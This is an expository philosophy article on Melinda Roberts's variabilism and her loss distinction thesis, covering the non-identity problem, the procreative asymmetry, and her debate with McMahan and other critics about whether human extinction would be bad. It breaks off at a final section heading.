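# Melinda Roberts's variabilism and the moral badness of human extinction

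## The ethics of creating people and Roberts's starting point

Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at The College of New Jersey, developed variabilism, a view in population ethics. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. Variabilism bears on whether anything bad would happen if everyone alive today lived a full, good life, nobody minded belonging to the last generation, and no one else ever came into existence. In this case, no one who ever lives is worse off. The only people who miss out are those who would have come next, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence matters morally.

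An outcome is one way history might unfold from here. In *Modal Ethics Part I*, Roberts (2016) calls an outcome accessible if agents are able to bring it about. A future in which somebody cures cancer by snapping their fingers is logically possible but not accessible. A person's wellbeing level in an outcome measures how good existing there is for that person. Philosophers in this field call a person happy if that level is above zero, meaning the life is worth having, and miserable if it is below zero, meaning the person would have been better off never existing. Roberts does not decide whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else, and she counts many mammals, birds and reptiles as persons. A merely possible person is someone who could have existed but never does in the outcome under discussion. If humanity goes extinct, the people who could have followed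 the last generation are merely possible in this sense.

On the total view, extinction is very bad because it forfeits an enormous amount of wellbeing. This view holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it. An outcome's value is therefore the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. In an example from *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, an outcome with 100 people at level 10 is as good as one with 200 people at level 5, since each contains 1,000 units of wellbeing. Adding a happy person and making an existing person happier are both ways of increasing the total.

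The total view implies what Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to set up the field, named the repugnant conclusion: a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept this, but Roberts does not. In *The Nonidentity Problem*, her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that if new happiness counts just as much as happiness for people who exist anyway, parents will often have a duty to keep having children even when each new child makes life much worse for the others.

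Jan Narveson summed up the rival view in 1976 when he wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". His slogan reflects the person-affecting intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone who does or will exist. On this view, the last generation does nothing bad by being the last.

The same intuition supports half of what Jeff McMahan, in a 1981 paper, called the asymmetry. The asymmetry combines two claims: it is wrong to create a miserable child, and it is not wrong to leave a happy child uncreated, other things equal (that is, if nobody else gains or loses). In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) gives the example of a third child she could have had but didn't. That child would have been happy and made nobody else worse off, yet she still thinks she was free to have it or not. Most people find each claim obvious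 on its own, but it is difficult to hold both. If the misery a child would suffer is a reason against creating it, the happiness another child would enjoy looks like a reason in favour. McMahan himself now argues against the second claim.

### The non-identity problem

The person-affecting intuition has a second difficulty, which many philosophers consider fatal. Who you are depends on which egg met which sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, or probably even a moment later, they would have had a different child. Large events change the timing of conceptions everywhere, and Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim we would have been born if no one had invented railways and motor cars.

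In Parfit's depletion case, a community can conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will be slightly better off for the next two centuries, but after that the quality of life will be much lower for a long time. Depletion seems plainly wrong. But the choice of policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living with the damage three centuries later would almost certainly never have existed under conservation. Their lives, though poorer, are still worth living. Depletion therefore appears to be worse for no one, and if what is bad must be bad for someone, the community has done nothing bad.

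Parfit thought that a great lowering of the quality of life must give us some moral reason against depletion, and he concluded that the right theory would not take a person-affecting form. The total view implies that depletion is worse if the populations are about the same size, because conservation then yields more wellbeing. If depletion can be bad without being bad for anyone, we can't conclude that extinction in the opening case isn't bad just because it is bad for no one who ever lives.

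### Roberts's reply

Roberts wants to keep the person-affecting intuition and also to agree that depletion is wrong. So she has to find somebody whom depletion harms.

Roberts first argues that philosophers have under-described their own cases. They usually describe only the outcome that came about and the one that would have come about otherwise. This omits other possible outcomes, as Gregory Kavka's slave child case shows. For $50,000, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child, whom Roberts calls Harry, has a hard life that is still worth living. If the couple had refused, they would very probably have conceived a different child, or none. But no law of nature stops them from refusing the contract and then conceiving at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way. In that third outcome, Harry exists and is free. The couple would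 not have taken this option, and they had no way to identify it. For Roberts that doesn't matter, because whether Harry suffers a loss depends on how well off he could have been, not on how well off he would have been.

There are reasons for this that have nothing to do with creating people. If I shoot you in the arm, I have harmed you, even if I would otherwise have shot you in the heart. A test that compares my act only with what would otherwise have happened wrongly implies that I haven't harmed you.

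An obvious objection is that the outcome in which Harry is free may be accessible but is extremely unlikely, so signing the contract still looks like the best thing that ever happened to him. Roberts (2007), in *The Non-identity Fallacy*, uses a lottery example to argue that this objection misuses the probabilities. An agent steals from the jackpot and then draws the winning number. The theft takes exactly 20.73 seconds, and that timing helps determine which number is drawn. Against all odds, William's number comes up, and he collects a smaller prize than he should have. Can the thief reply that without the theft William would almost certainly have won nothing?

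The answer is surely no, and Roberts traces the mistake to two errors that are easy to slip between. The first is to compare what William actually got after the theft with what he could only have expected without it. The second arises when we compare his prospects just before the act, and assume that the theft gave him a better chance of winning. It didn't, because nobody knew beforehand that it would take 20.73 seconds, and the thief could have copied whatever timing she could foresee without taking the money, for instance by standing there taking deep breaths. William's chance was minute either way, and the prize was bigger without the theft.

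People who live after depletion are in William's position. Suppose Jaime is one of them. Let *p* be the chance, judged just before the choice on the information then available, that Jaime ever exists if the community depletes, and let *q* be the corresponding chance if it conserves in whichever way is best for him. Let *w* be his wellbeing if he exists after depletion and *v* his wellbeing if he exists after conservation. Roberts assigns zero to never existing, so Jaime's expected wellbeing is *p* × *w* under depletion and *q* × *v* under conservation. Since *v* is greater than *w*, conservation is better for Jaime as long as *q* is no smaller than *p*. Depletion then harms him, so the community can no longer use the person-affecting intuition to excuse its choice.

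The argument depends on the claim about *p* and *q*. Two chances can both be minute while one is a thousand times the other. Roberts treats them as effectively equal because of the copying step. The agents can build into conservation anything they can foresee about how depletion would affect conceptions, and what they cannot foresee does not improve Jaime's chances beforehand. That is convincing for a couple, who can pretend to sign a contract and then go to the same hotel. It is harder to picture for a whole society over two hundred years, although even there it is hard to name any foreseeable effect of depletion that would favour Jaime in particular.

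The reply is also limited, as Roberts says, to cases where the problem depends on the low odds of a particular person's existing. It does not apply to a child whose genetic disorder no one could have prevented except by having a different child. Roberts and the philosopher David Wasserman suggest that in such cases it is less clear that the parents do wrong at all. The reply also does not cover a fertility treatment that actually raises a particular child's chance of existing while adding some risk of a defect. By Roberts's own test, that treatment does not harm the child.

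### Is the harm big enough?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists Greene among Roberts's critics. In "Roberts on Depletion", published in *Utilitas*, Greene grants that the harm Roberts identifies exists but objects that it seems many orders of magnitude too small to explain why depletion is wrong.

To see why, suppose that Jaime's chance of existing is one in a billion billion under either policy, which is surely generous, and that his level would be 5 after depletion and 8 after conservation. His expected wellbeing is then lower under depletion by three billion-billionths of a unit. If ten billion people have the same loss, the total is still only three hundred-millionths of a unit. The people alive now gain slightly from depletion, and even a slight gain is vastly larger than that total. So if these are the quantities to weigh, the problem is worse than a weak explanation,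 because depletion comes out ahead.

Roberts saw the difficulty before Greene raised it. In a note to her 2007 paper, she asks whether to measure the harm to Jaime by the very small gap in expected wellbeing or by the much larger gap between his actual wellbeing and the most he could have had. She doesn't settle the question but says that we are free to use the second measure. We would then use expected wellbeing to establish that the act did harm and actual wellbeing to measure how much. On the numbers above, Jaime loses 3 units rather than a few billion-billionths, and a loss of that size across ten billion people is a very serious wrong.

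Roberts therefore has an answer of about the right size, but it lacks a defence. The larger measure compares Jaime's life with one that hardly any attempt at conservation would have given him. It also risks implying that nearly everyone suffers a large loss, since for nearly everyone there is some accessible outcome in which things go much better. This does not trouble Roberts, who is willing to say that a child helped by a charity suffers harm relative to how the child would have fared had donors given more. A critic could also fairly ask why it is legitimate to use expected values for one half of the verdict and actual values for the other, when she objected that the non-identity argument mixes up the two. She might reply that she uses each consistently for a fixed purpose. The encyclopedia entry, which she revised in 2024, restates the probability argument and names Greene as a critic,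 but does not address the question of size.

### From personalism to the loss distinction thesis

The theory behind these replies has gone by several names, and its content has also changed. Roberts first stated it in full in her book *Child Versus Childmaker* (1998). In *Scholarship*, her annotated list of publications, she describes the book's position as a form of person-affecting consequentialism. On this view, agents should maximize wellbeing for each existing or future person individually rather than in aggregate, with exceptions where one person's gain is another's loss. The book called this view "personalism", according to Tilsley's Monash University master's thesis, *Procreation, Population and Permissibility* (2014).

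According to Tilsley, personalism had four principles. First, no one wrongs a person who never exists. Second, no one wrongs a person who has as much wellbeing as any accessible outcome would give them. Third, agents wrong a person who exists if they could have made that person better off without making anyone else worse off or adding anyone new. Fourth, a choice is permissible if and only if it wrongs nobody.

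In this early version, people who never exist drop out of the account almost entirely. The 2007 paper mostly keeps this position, saying that such people cannot suffer harm, but a note concedes that it may make sense to say that leaving someone out of existence harms them. Roberts adds that any such harm has no moral relevance. That concession became the main idea of *Abortion and the Moral Significance of Merely Possible Persons* (2010), which presents the view under the name variabilism. In the book, merely possible people matter just as everyone else does, and never existing can be a real loss to them, but they matter "variably". A loss counts in full if the person who bears it does or will exist, and not at all if that person never exists. Roberts applied this view to abortion. On her account a person begins with consciousness, so an early abortion means that someone never comes into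 existence, and that loss does not count. A late abortion, however, may take existence away from someone who already has it.

*The Existence Puzzles* (2024) widened this into a general approach to population ethics. In a review, Bykvist (2024) describes the book as an attempt to reconcile the idea that we ought to produce the best consequences with the seemingly conflicting idea that we should be neutral about creating happy people. He counts nine moral principles in it, which Roberts offers as solutions to five puzzles, the first of which is the asymmetry.

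Roberts now calls the core of her view the "loss distinction thesis". She introduced the name in a paper she gave in Oxford in June 2025, at a conference in McMahan's honour, and says in a note that she used to call it variabilism.

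## Variabilism: which losses count against an outcome

Roberts's view is a rule about losses. A person has a loss in an outcome when agents could have given that person more wellbeing but didn't. Roberts applied this test to Harry, the slave child, and *Abortion and the Moral Significance of Merely Possible Persons* (Roberts 2010) extends it to people who never exist. Pain alone isn't a loss, since a painful vaccination may be part of the best outcome agents could have given a child. A person can also have a loss without anyone having wronged them.

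A loss is ordinary if the person who bears it does or will exist in the outcome where they bear it, and existential if not. In the 2010 version of variabilism, a loss matters for judging an act, or any alternative to that act, if and only if it is ordinary. Roberts kept this rule in a 2011 article, which Richard Yetter Chappell (2016) quotes in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*.

The loss distinction thesis of 2025 still makes a person's existence in an outcome necessary for their loss there to count, but no longer sufficient. Roberts still thinks ordinary losses count in full, but she now relies on other moral principles to establish this. The change affects the structure of the view more than its verdicts. Even in 2010, variabilism only identified which losses to weigh, and Roberts used a separate theory of permissible action to weigh them.

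### Losses, not people

In her 2010 book, Roberts rejects Exclusion, the view that merely possible people don't matter, although it is the quickest way to defend the freedom not to have children. Suppose a couple would gain a little by having a child who would live in agony. Under Exclusion, whether it is permissible to have the child depends on whether they actually do. If they don't, the child is merely possible, so only their own small loss counts, and they should have had the child. If they do, the child exists and matters, and they have done something terrible.

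The opposite position, Inclusion, counts every loss that anyone bears in any outcome, as the total view does. Roberts thinks this ignores an obvious moral difference between not creating a child and neglecting one who exists.

Variabilism avoids both positions by distinguishing between losses rather than between people, and it divides your losses in the same way as anyone else's. Never being conceived would have been a loss to you, but it wouldn't have counted against what your parents did.

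A case that Roberts calls Addition plus shows why she wants merely possible people to matter. It has three accessible outcomes and two people, *p* and *q*:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of *p* | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Wellbeing of *q* | never exists | 1 | 5 |

In the draft book *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) introduces a nearly identical case by first showing only x and y. On that information x looks worse, because *p* could have had 12 and *q*'s life in y is worth living. She then adds z, which shows that *q* could have had 5. In y, *p* does so well partly at *q*'s expense. *q* might be *p*'s slave, or an organ donor. That explains why it is all right for *p* to have only 10 in x. But if x is the actual world, *q* never exists, so this explanation depends on a merely possible person mattering. Anyone who denies that *q* matters seems forced to say that *p*'s loss of 2 makes x worse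 than y.

Although *q* matters, *q*'s loss in x doesn't count against x, because *q* doesn't exist there. In x, *p* loses 2 and *q* loses 5. In y, *q* loses 4. In z, *p* loses 7. If we add up every loss, y does best with 4, against 7 for each of the others, and we end up recommending slavery. If we leave out *q*'s loss in x, x does best with 2. Roberts doesn't endorse adding up losses like this whenever people's interests conflict, and she claims only that x is at least as good as y. But the sums show how leaving out that one loss changes which outcome does best, even though *q* still matters.

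The same distinction between losses yields both halves of the asymmetry. Suppose a couple could have a child whose wellbeing would be -10. If they have the child, the child loses 10 compared with never existing. The child exists in that outcome, so the loss counts. Now suppose the child's wellbeing would be +10. If they don't have the child, the child again loses 10, but never exists in that outcome, so the loss doesn't count.

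On Roberts's view, a gain counts when it reverses an ordinary loss. By never existing, the miserable child avoids an ordinary loss of 10, so the gain counts even though the child isn't there to receive it. If gains counted only for people who exist in the outcome, nobody could ever be better off never having existed, and we couldn't say that sparing the miserable child was good for that child. A happy child's gain from coming into existence reverses only an existential loss, so it doesn't count.

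### Ranking the outcomes

The loss distinction thesis can't rank outcomes by itself. Roberts uses two further principles. The existence condition is a necessary condition for one outcome to be worse than another. She states it formally in a paper that Campbell and Torpman (2023) included in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*:

*x is worse than y only if there is a person p and an accessible outcome z such that p does or will exist in x, and x is worse for p than z.*

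Here z can be y, but it needn't be. The Pareto reduction principle gives a sufficient condition:

*x is worse than y if everyone who exists in y also exists in x, x is worse than y for someone in x, and y is worse than x for no one in y.*

The existence condition implies that not creating a happy child doesn't make things worse, other things equal, because nobody in that outcome has a loss. The Pareto reduction principle implies that creating a miserable child does make things worse.

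Bykvist uses a child called Charlotte to show how the principles work together. He gives no wellbeing levels, so suppose that in A her parents don't create her, in B they create her at 5, and in C they create her at 10. Nobody else's wellbeing differs between the three, and no accessible outcome is better for anyone than C. The ranking follows in four steps:

1. By the existence condition, A isn't worse than C, because nobody in A has a loss. C isn't worse than A either, because Charlotte could not have had more than 10.
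2. If neither of two outcomes is worse than the other, they are equally good. Philosophers call this assumption trichotomy. So A and C are equally good.
3. By the Pareto reduction principle, B is worse than C, because the same people exist in both and Charlotte is worse off in B.
4. Since B is worse than C, and C is as good as A, B is worse than A.

Surprisingly, Charlotte's parents would have done better not to have her than to choose B, even though in B she is happy and nobody else has lost anything. Roberts calls adding a person "morally hazardous" rather than neutral because it can make things worse but can't, on its own, make them better. Charlotte's parents are free not to have her, but if they have her, they must give her 10.

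The existence condition allows for a third outcome because comparing outcomes only two at a time leads to a contradiction. Charlotte isn't worse off in B than in A, so on a pairwise test B wouldn't be worse than A. B and A would then be equally good. A and C would also be equally good, so B and C would be too. But C is plainly better than B. John Broome used a case with this structure to argue against Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. He concluded that there is exactly one wellbeing level at which adding a person is neutral.

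In the paper for Campbell and Torpman's volume, Roberts objects to Broome's solution whichever neutral level he picks. If the level is 5, C is better than A, and Charlotte's parents do wrong by not having her. If it is 10, a couple whose child could never have more than 5 do wrong by having that child, even if they do everything they can for it. Roberts is more sympathetic to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who gives up trichotomy and says that A is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as B or C. They reach the same practical verdicts, permitting A and C and forbidding B, but disagree about whether B is worse than A. Roberts allows that "perhaps we can go either way", but she keeps trichotomy because she finds it hard to see how it could fail when we compare outcomes on a single scale of moral value. Rabinowicz would presumably reply that the existence of such a scale is what they dispute.

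Roberts also wants each outcome to have a value, so that we can compare outcomes by their values, as we do on the total view. As Bykvist explains, she replaces each person's wellbeing with an adjusted figure and adds these up. Charlotte's adjusted figure is zero in C, because she has as much wellbeing as she could have had, and zero in A, where she never exists. In B it is negative, and if we let it equal her loss, it is 5 - 10 = -5. So A, B and C have the values 0, -5 and 0, which means that Charlotte's happy life in B lowers the value of that outcome.

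That figure of -5 depends on C being accessible. If 5 were the most anyone could do for Charlotte, her adjusted figure in B would be zero and B would be as good as A. B would then seem to have two different values, even though it contains the same people at the same levels in both cases. Roberts avoids this contradiction by counting what agents could have done instead as part of an outcome's identity. A B from which C was accessible and a B from which it wasn't are therefore two different outcomes, each with its own fixed value. As a result, we can no longer rank two outcomes only by who exists in them and how well off they are.

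Variabilism would be untenable if merely logically possible outcomes counted too. For any happy life we can imagine a happier one, perhaps in a world without gravity or death, so nearly every life would contain a loss and make things worse. Roberts gives the example of saving a child's life at the cost of a leg. The fact that we also save the leg in some magical world doesn't make the rescue any less good.

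### The charge of arbitrariness

Variabilism needs to explain why a loss stops counting just because the person who bears it doesn't exist. In the blog post *Non-identity, Variability and Actualist Partiality*, Chappell (2013) wrote that variabilism fits some central intuitions but seems to "lack any theoretical rationale". In the 2016 paper, Chappell suggests that it is ad hoc and asks why the benefits of existing don't count.

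Johann Frick makes a similar complaint in an appendix on variabilism in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), though he defends the asymmetry himself. He asks why giving existing people gains doesn't always matter if avoiding losses for them always does. Roberts had addressed this in 2011 by saying that if gains counted wherever the beneficiary exists, we would fail to account for the asymmetry. Frick thinks Roberts thereby concedes that the only point in variabilism's favour is that it yields the asymmetry.

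Roberts replied in the comments on Chappell's blog post that she had not offered variabilism as an argument for the asymmetry. Many philosophers thought that the asymmetry's two halves contradict each other, and variabilism shows that they are consistent. This reply answers much of his charge, because a proof of consistency doesn't need an independent motive for its assumptions. It also means that variabilism gives someone who doubts the asymmetry no reason to accept it.

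She also argues that the line isn't arbitrary, since an ordinary loss has a subject in the outcome, "a flesh and blood creature who suffers", and an existential loss has none. This is a real reason for drawing the line there, but I doubt it would persuade Frick. The happy child is also a flesh and blood creature in the outcome where the child enjoys life, and Frick wants to know why the gain in that outcome doesn't count.

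Frick thinks he can explain what Roberts leaves unexplained. He compares having children with making promises. If I make you a promise, I have reason to keep it, but that gives me no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. He argues that our reasons to give people wellbeing are likewise conditional on their existing.

His other objection concerns a woman who can have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one. Frick thinks it matters that she have the happier child, and variabilism can't explain why, since neither choice involves an ordinary loss. Roberts accepts this result. In the paper for Campbell and Torpman's volume, she considers a choice between one child at 90 and another at 50, where neither could have had more, and ranks the outcomes as equally good. But if the second child could have had 60, the outcome with that child at 50 is worse than both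 alternatives. So the woman does wrong by having a child at 50 if she could have raised that child's level to 60, but not if her only alternative was a different child at 90. People who find that hard to believe will prefer Frick's account, on which she has reason to choose the happier child if she is going to have one at all.

### The apple and the existing person

Chappell rejects the asymmetry altogether. He thinks it seems plausible only because pregnancy and parenthood are so demanding. In his "Distant Realm" case, which removes those demands, a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence unless you pluck and eat a particular apple, and you can never reach the place where they will live. Chappell thinks you have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

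Variabilism gives the opposite verdict. If you would enjoy the apple even slightly, the Pareto reduction principle implies that leaving it is the worse outcome, because leaving it is worse for you and eating it is worse for nobody who would then exist. Bykvist's objection about human extinction has the same structure. Roberts could reply with the example of her own uncreated third child. But Chappell's answer to that example is that a duty to procreate would intrude on people's bodies and life plans even if it didn't lower their wellbeing, much as a duty to have sex would. The apple case involves no such intrusion, so it is a cleaner test and a hard case for Roberts.

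Roberts and Chappell also disagree about what to infer from a case that favours Roberts. Ann exists, and her wellbeing is barely above zero. You can either greatly improve her life or create Ben, who would be as well off as Ann would have become. Surely Ann comes first, and variabilism explains why, since only Ann's loss would count. Chappell agrees about Ann but thinks weaker principles explain it just as well. Perhaps we should give priority to people who are badly off, and Ben isn't badly off if he never exists. When Chappell replaces Ann with Annabelle, who is already very well off, he finds it less clear that she should come first. Or perhaps we may be partial to people who will exist whatever we decide, giving Ben's interest in existing some weight, but less.

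Roberts challenges those who give existential losses a reduced weight to state the exchange rate. If I let my existing child's wellbeing fall from 10 to zero, can I make up for it by having twenty more happy children, or thirty, or forty? She thinks no number would be enough. Chappell leaves the exact weight open. Roberts's question is fair, but we rarely have exact exchange rates between moral considerations, and we don't usually conclude from this that the lighter one weighs nothing.

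Chappell discusses a case in which variabilism might seem to do better than partiality. You can create nobody, Ann with wellbeing 1 and Ben with 9, or Ann alone with 10. The last two options contain the same total wellbeing, but creating both children seems unfair to Ann, who could have had 10. Variabilism counts Ann's loss of 9 if you create both, but ignores Ben's loss if you create Ann alone. Partiality towards people who will exist anyway doesn't support this verdict, since neither child has to exist. Chappell thinks a principle against choices we would have reason to regret could give the same result while still giving weight to existence.

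### Nonexistence, inaccessible worlds and Charles

All of this assumes that we can compare existing with never existing, and Bykvist questions whether Roberts is entitled to assume that. If the zero she assigns to never existing means a neutral level of wellbeing, nobody exists to have that level. Roberts seems to mean only that there is no wellbeing, and compares this to saying that there is zero sugar in the kitchen when there is no sugar. But then, Bykvist says, it is misleading to talk of losses, because being worse off means having a lower level of wellbeing, not having no level at all.

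Roberts has argued that if continuing to live can be worse for someone than dying, although they won't exist after they die, then existing can likewise be worse for a miserable child than never existing. Chappell replies that a person who dies has at least existed, so there is someone for the claim to be about. In 2025, Roberts called her disagreement with McMahan on this point small and technical, since he accepts that existence can benefit a person even though he denies that it is better for them than never existing. But she still needs some such comparison, because if existence were never worse for anyone than nonexistence, she couldn't use the Pareto reduction principle to condemn creating the miserable child.

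Bykvist also objects to restricting value to accessible outcomes. Imagine two worlds whose only creatures are animals that can't act as moral agents, so that neither world is accessible to anyone. In one, every creature lives in bliss, and in the other, every creature suffers horribly. The blissful world still seems better, and it seems fitting to prefer it. If Roberts agrees, the puzzles she has solved about choices may arise again for preferences. In her paper for Campbell and Torpman's volume, she defends the restriction by saying that she is interested specifically in moral value. She says that a merely logically possible world where we all live forever in perfect happiness is morally no better than our own. Her position is consistent, but she needs another word for the way in which the blissful world is better.

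Bykvist's last example is an objection to the adjusted values. It changes Charlotte's case so that if her parents choose A, they create a different child, Charles, whose life is at -3. Charles could have avoided that loss by never existing, so A now has a value of -3. B still has a value of -5, because Charlotte has 5 when she could have had 10. A, where the child suffers, therefore ranks above B, where the child is happy.

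Bykvist suspects that Roberts would want to adjust Charles's figure further, perhaps using a priority principle that she suggests in the book but doesn't spell out. The bad ranking comes from adding numbers to the existence condition and the Pareto reduction principle, which don't produce it by themselves. Neither child exists in the other's outcome, so the Pareto reduction principle doesn't apply to A and B, and the existence condition allows either to be worse. C still has the highest value, so the parents should choose it. But if they refuse, the adjusted values rank creating a child whose life is worse than nothing above creating one who is happy but could have been happier.

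## Whether extinction is bad when it harms no one alive

Roberts isolates the question of extinction with two outcomes in which everyone alive today does equally well:

| | Survival | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of each existing person | 10 | 10 |
| Wellbeing of each additional person | 10 | never exists |

No other outcome is accessible, so nobody could have had more than 10. Roberts describes three ways to rank the two outcomes. Antinatalists think survival is worse, even though the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. Häyry and Sukenick defend such a position in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024). Pronatalists, including McMahan, think extinction is worse. McMahan considers it the worst of all practically possible events, a conviction Roberts calls the extinction intuition. Her own position, restricted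 neutrality, is that neither outcome is worse.

The restriction is that no accessible outcome may be better for the additional people. If they could have had 10 but get only 9, survival ranks below extinction, for the same reason that giving Charlotte 5 ranked below not having her. In any real future, somebody will have less than they could have had, so the strict version of restricted neutrality is neutral about almost no real future. When existing people do equally well either way, it usually ranks extinction above survival, as antinatalists do.

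Roberts calls this version very stringent and suggests a looser one that ignores a third outcome if morality rules it out, perhaps because it would help future people only by treating someone else terribly. The looser version excuses shortfalls that nobody could rightly have prevented, but not plain neglect.

### McMahan's explanation

Since *Problems of Population Theory*, the 1981 essay in which he named the asymmetry, McMahan has asked what reasons we have to secure humanity's survival. He answers in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation", a lecture he gave in February 2024 (Scripps College, *2024 Philip and Franciszka Merlan Lecture*, 2024). In his abstract for a later version (University of Illinois, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, 2025), he says that extinction would frustrate the interests of people alive at the time, and perhaps those of people in the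 past. But if extinction is as bad as many of us think, he argues, the main explanation must be the absence of a vast number of good lives. In that case we must have a moral reason to create people just because their lives would be good, which common sense denies.

To support this explanation, McMahan uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile, so humanity dies out with them. Roberts supplies the numbers:

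| | Many people refuse the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of each existing person | 8 | 10 |
| Wellbeing of each additional person | 10 | never exists |

McMahan thinks the outcome is worse if everyone takes the pill, even though the pill is better for everyone who ever lives in that outcome. He concludes that the explanation of why it is worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives and now never will.

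Roberts finds the case outlandish because it asks us to imagine that wellbeing comes from a pill and that people don't much mind a world without babies. She accepts it for the sake of argument, along with three points McMahan draws from it. The first is that people who never exist matter for their own sakes, not only because their happiness would raise the total. The second is that they matter whether or not they are actual, and the third is that a good life benefits the person who has it.

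She argues that these points aren't enough to establish the extinction intuition. A person can matter as much as anyone else even if only some of that person's losses count. McMahan therefore needs a fourth point: a person's loss in an outcome where they never exist counts about as much against that outcome as a similar loss would if they existed. The loss distinction thesis is inconsistent with this point but consistent with the other three, so he can't simply assume that the thesis is false.

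Roberts is right about the gap, but her fourth point is stronger than anything McMahan needs. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, a comment on the antinatalist Christopher Belshaw, says that we have a real but weaker reason to create well-off people. He ranks our reasons in the following order, from strongest to weakest, for goods and evils of the same size:

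1. not to harm someone who will exist anyway;
2. not to create someone whose life would contain the harm;
3. to benefit someone who will exist anyway;
4. to create someone whose life would contain the benefit.

Even a very weak reason of the fourth kind could explain why taking the pill is worse. Suppose that eight billion people each gain 2 from it, for a total of 16 billion, and that an existential loss counts for only a hundredth of an ordinary one, so that each missing life at 10 counts for 0.1. More than 160 billion missing lives would then outweigh the gain. So McMahan needs existential losses to have some weight and to be addable, but he doesn't need them to count as much as ordinary ones.

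### The happy child and the miserable child

McMahan's first argument appeals to parity. Nearly everyone accepts that a child's future misery is a reason not to create that child, and the reason applies even though the child may never exist. A happy child also matters and has just as much at stake, so the happy child's future happiness is a reason to create that child.

Roberts agrees that the two cases are alike in all these ways. But under the loss distinction thesis, only the miserable child's loss counts, so the parity argument works only for someone who already rejects the thesis.

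McMahan's comment on Belshaw gives a version of the argument that is harder to answer. If we would have reason to end a life of agony as soon as it began, we have reason not to start it. Likewise, if we would have reason to save a good life as soon as it began, it seems we have reason to start it. Roberts can reply that once the life has begun, losing it is an ordinary loss.

This reply makes the moral weight of a loss depend heavily on when consciousness begins, because on Roberts's view that is when a person begins to exist. If a fetus that would have had a wonderful life dies a second before becoming conscious, the loss of that life has no moral weight, but it has full weight if the fetus dies a second after becoming conscious.

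McMahan's account has no such jump. He thinks the strength of your present interest in a future good depends on how closely you are connected to your later self by memory, character and similar relations. A newly conscious fetus has hardly any of these connections, so on his account our reason to give it a benefit in adulthood is only slightly stronger than our reason to create someone who would enjoy the same benefit. Anyone who finds the jump implausible has some reason to doubt that existential losses weigh nothing.

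### The distant planet

McMahan's other argument concerns a distant planet that we could fill with people. Most of them would have good lives, but among so many, some are statistically certain to have lives worse than nothing. In Roberts's version, the large majority have a wellbeing of 10 and a much smaller group have -10. If the asymmetry is correct, the misery counts against settling the planet but the happiness doesn't count in favour, so we must leave it empty.

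McMahan thinks we should settle it. He also points out that the same reasoning applies on Earth, where the balance of moral reasons may favour extinction if good lives can't make up for bad ones. Restricted neutrality would then lead to antinatalism once we admit that some future people will be miserable.

Roberts calls the argument close to perfect and agrees that settling the planet must at least be permissible. But she denies that this is because the happy settlers outweigh the miserable ones. She considers the choice from each possible settler's position. Nobody knows beforehand who will do badly, so each is far more likely to have a good life than a bad one. If one settler in a hundred will be miserable, each settler's expected wellbeing, given that they exist, is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (-10) = 9.8.

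She compares this with a gamble on your own child, who already exists and will have a lifetime wellbeing of zero if you do nothing. The gamble will very probably make the child's life much better, but it carries a small risk of pushing the child's wellbeing below zero. You do nothing wrong by taking it, even if it turns out badly. Roberts suspects that refusing would be wrong. But she doesn't think we must settle the planet, because in that case we can also choose not to bring the possible settlers into existence, which is permissible too.

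The comparison is less convincing if some settlers are miserable because of a severe disorder they have had from conception. Such a person may have a bad life in every accessible outcome in which they exist. The agents don't know who these people are, so from their position everyone faces a good gamble. But unlike your child, such a settler never had a chance of a good life.

Roberts also accepts that the settled planet, with its miserable minority, is a worse outcome than the empty one. The Pareto reduction principle implies this because settling the planet is worse for the miserable settlers, while leaving it empty is worse for nobody who exists if it is left empty. This holds even if only one person is miserable among a billion happy ones.

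By the same principle, extinction is the better outcome if existing people do equally well either way and even one additional person would have a life worse than nothing. Roberts's opening table avoids this result only because every additional person in it has a wellbeing level of 10. In realistic versions of the case, she agrees with the antinatalists that extinction is better, but not about what we are allowed to do.

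This makes her link between outcomes and choices harder to defend. Roberts calls herself a type of maximizing consequentialist and says that the ranking of outcomes and the evaluation of choices are usually closely connected. She adds that the connection often fails when probabilities are involved, and cites the gamble on your own child as the clearest evidence. But that gamble will probably produce a better outcome than doing nothing, while settling the planet can't. Even if every settler were as happy as possible, the result would only be as good as the empty planet, and since some settlers are certain to be miserable, it will be worse.

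Probabilities can explain why you may risk a worse outcome in the hope of a better one, but it is harder to see how they could justify knowingly choosing a worse outcome with no chance of a better one. Roberts can say that what is permissible depends on each person's prospects, however the outcomes rank. This is coherent, but the ranking then guides our choices much less than a maximizing consequentialist would normally want.

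In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) offers another way to keep the asymmetry without such antinatalist results. Pummer thinks the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, but the happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. A permitting reason can help justify an act without making it wrong to refrain. On this view, the settlers' happiness can help justify settling the planet, though nobody has to settle it. The difficulty is explaining why one settler's happiness should help justify another's misery. Roberts doesn't have to explain this, because her test considers each person separately.

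### Giving existential losses a smaller weight

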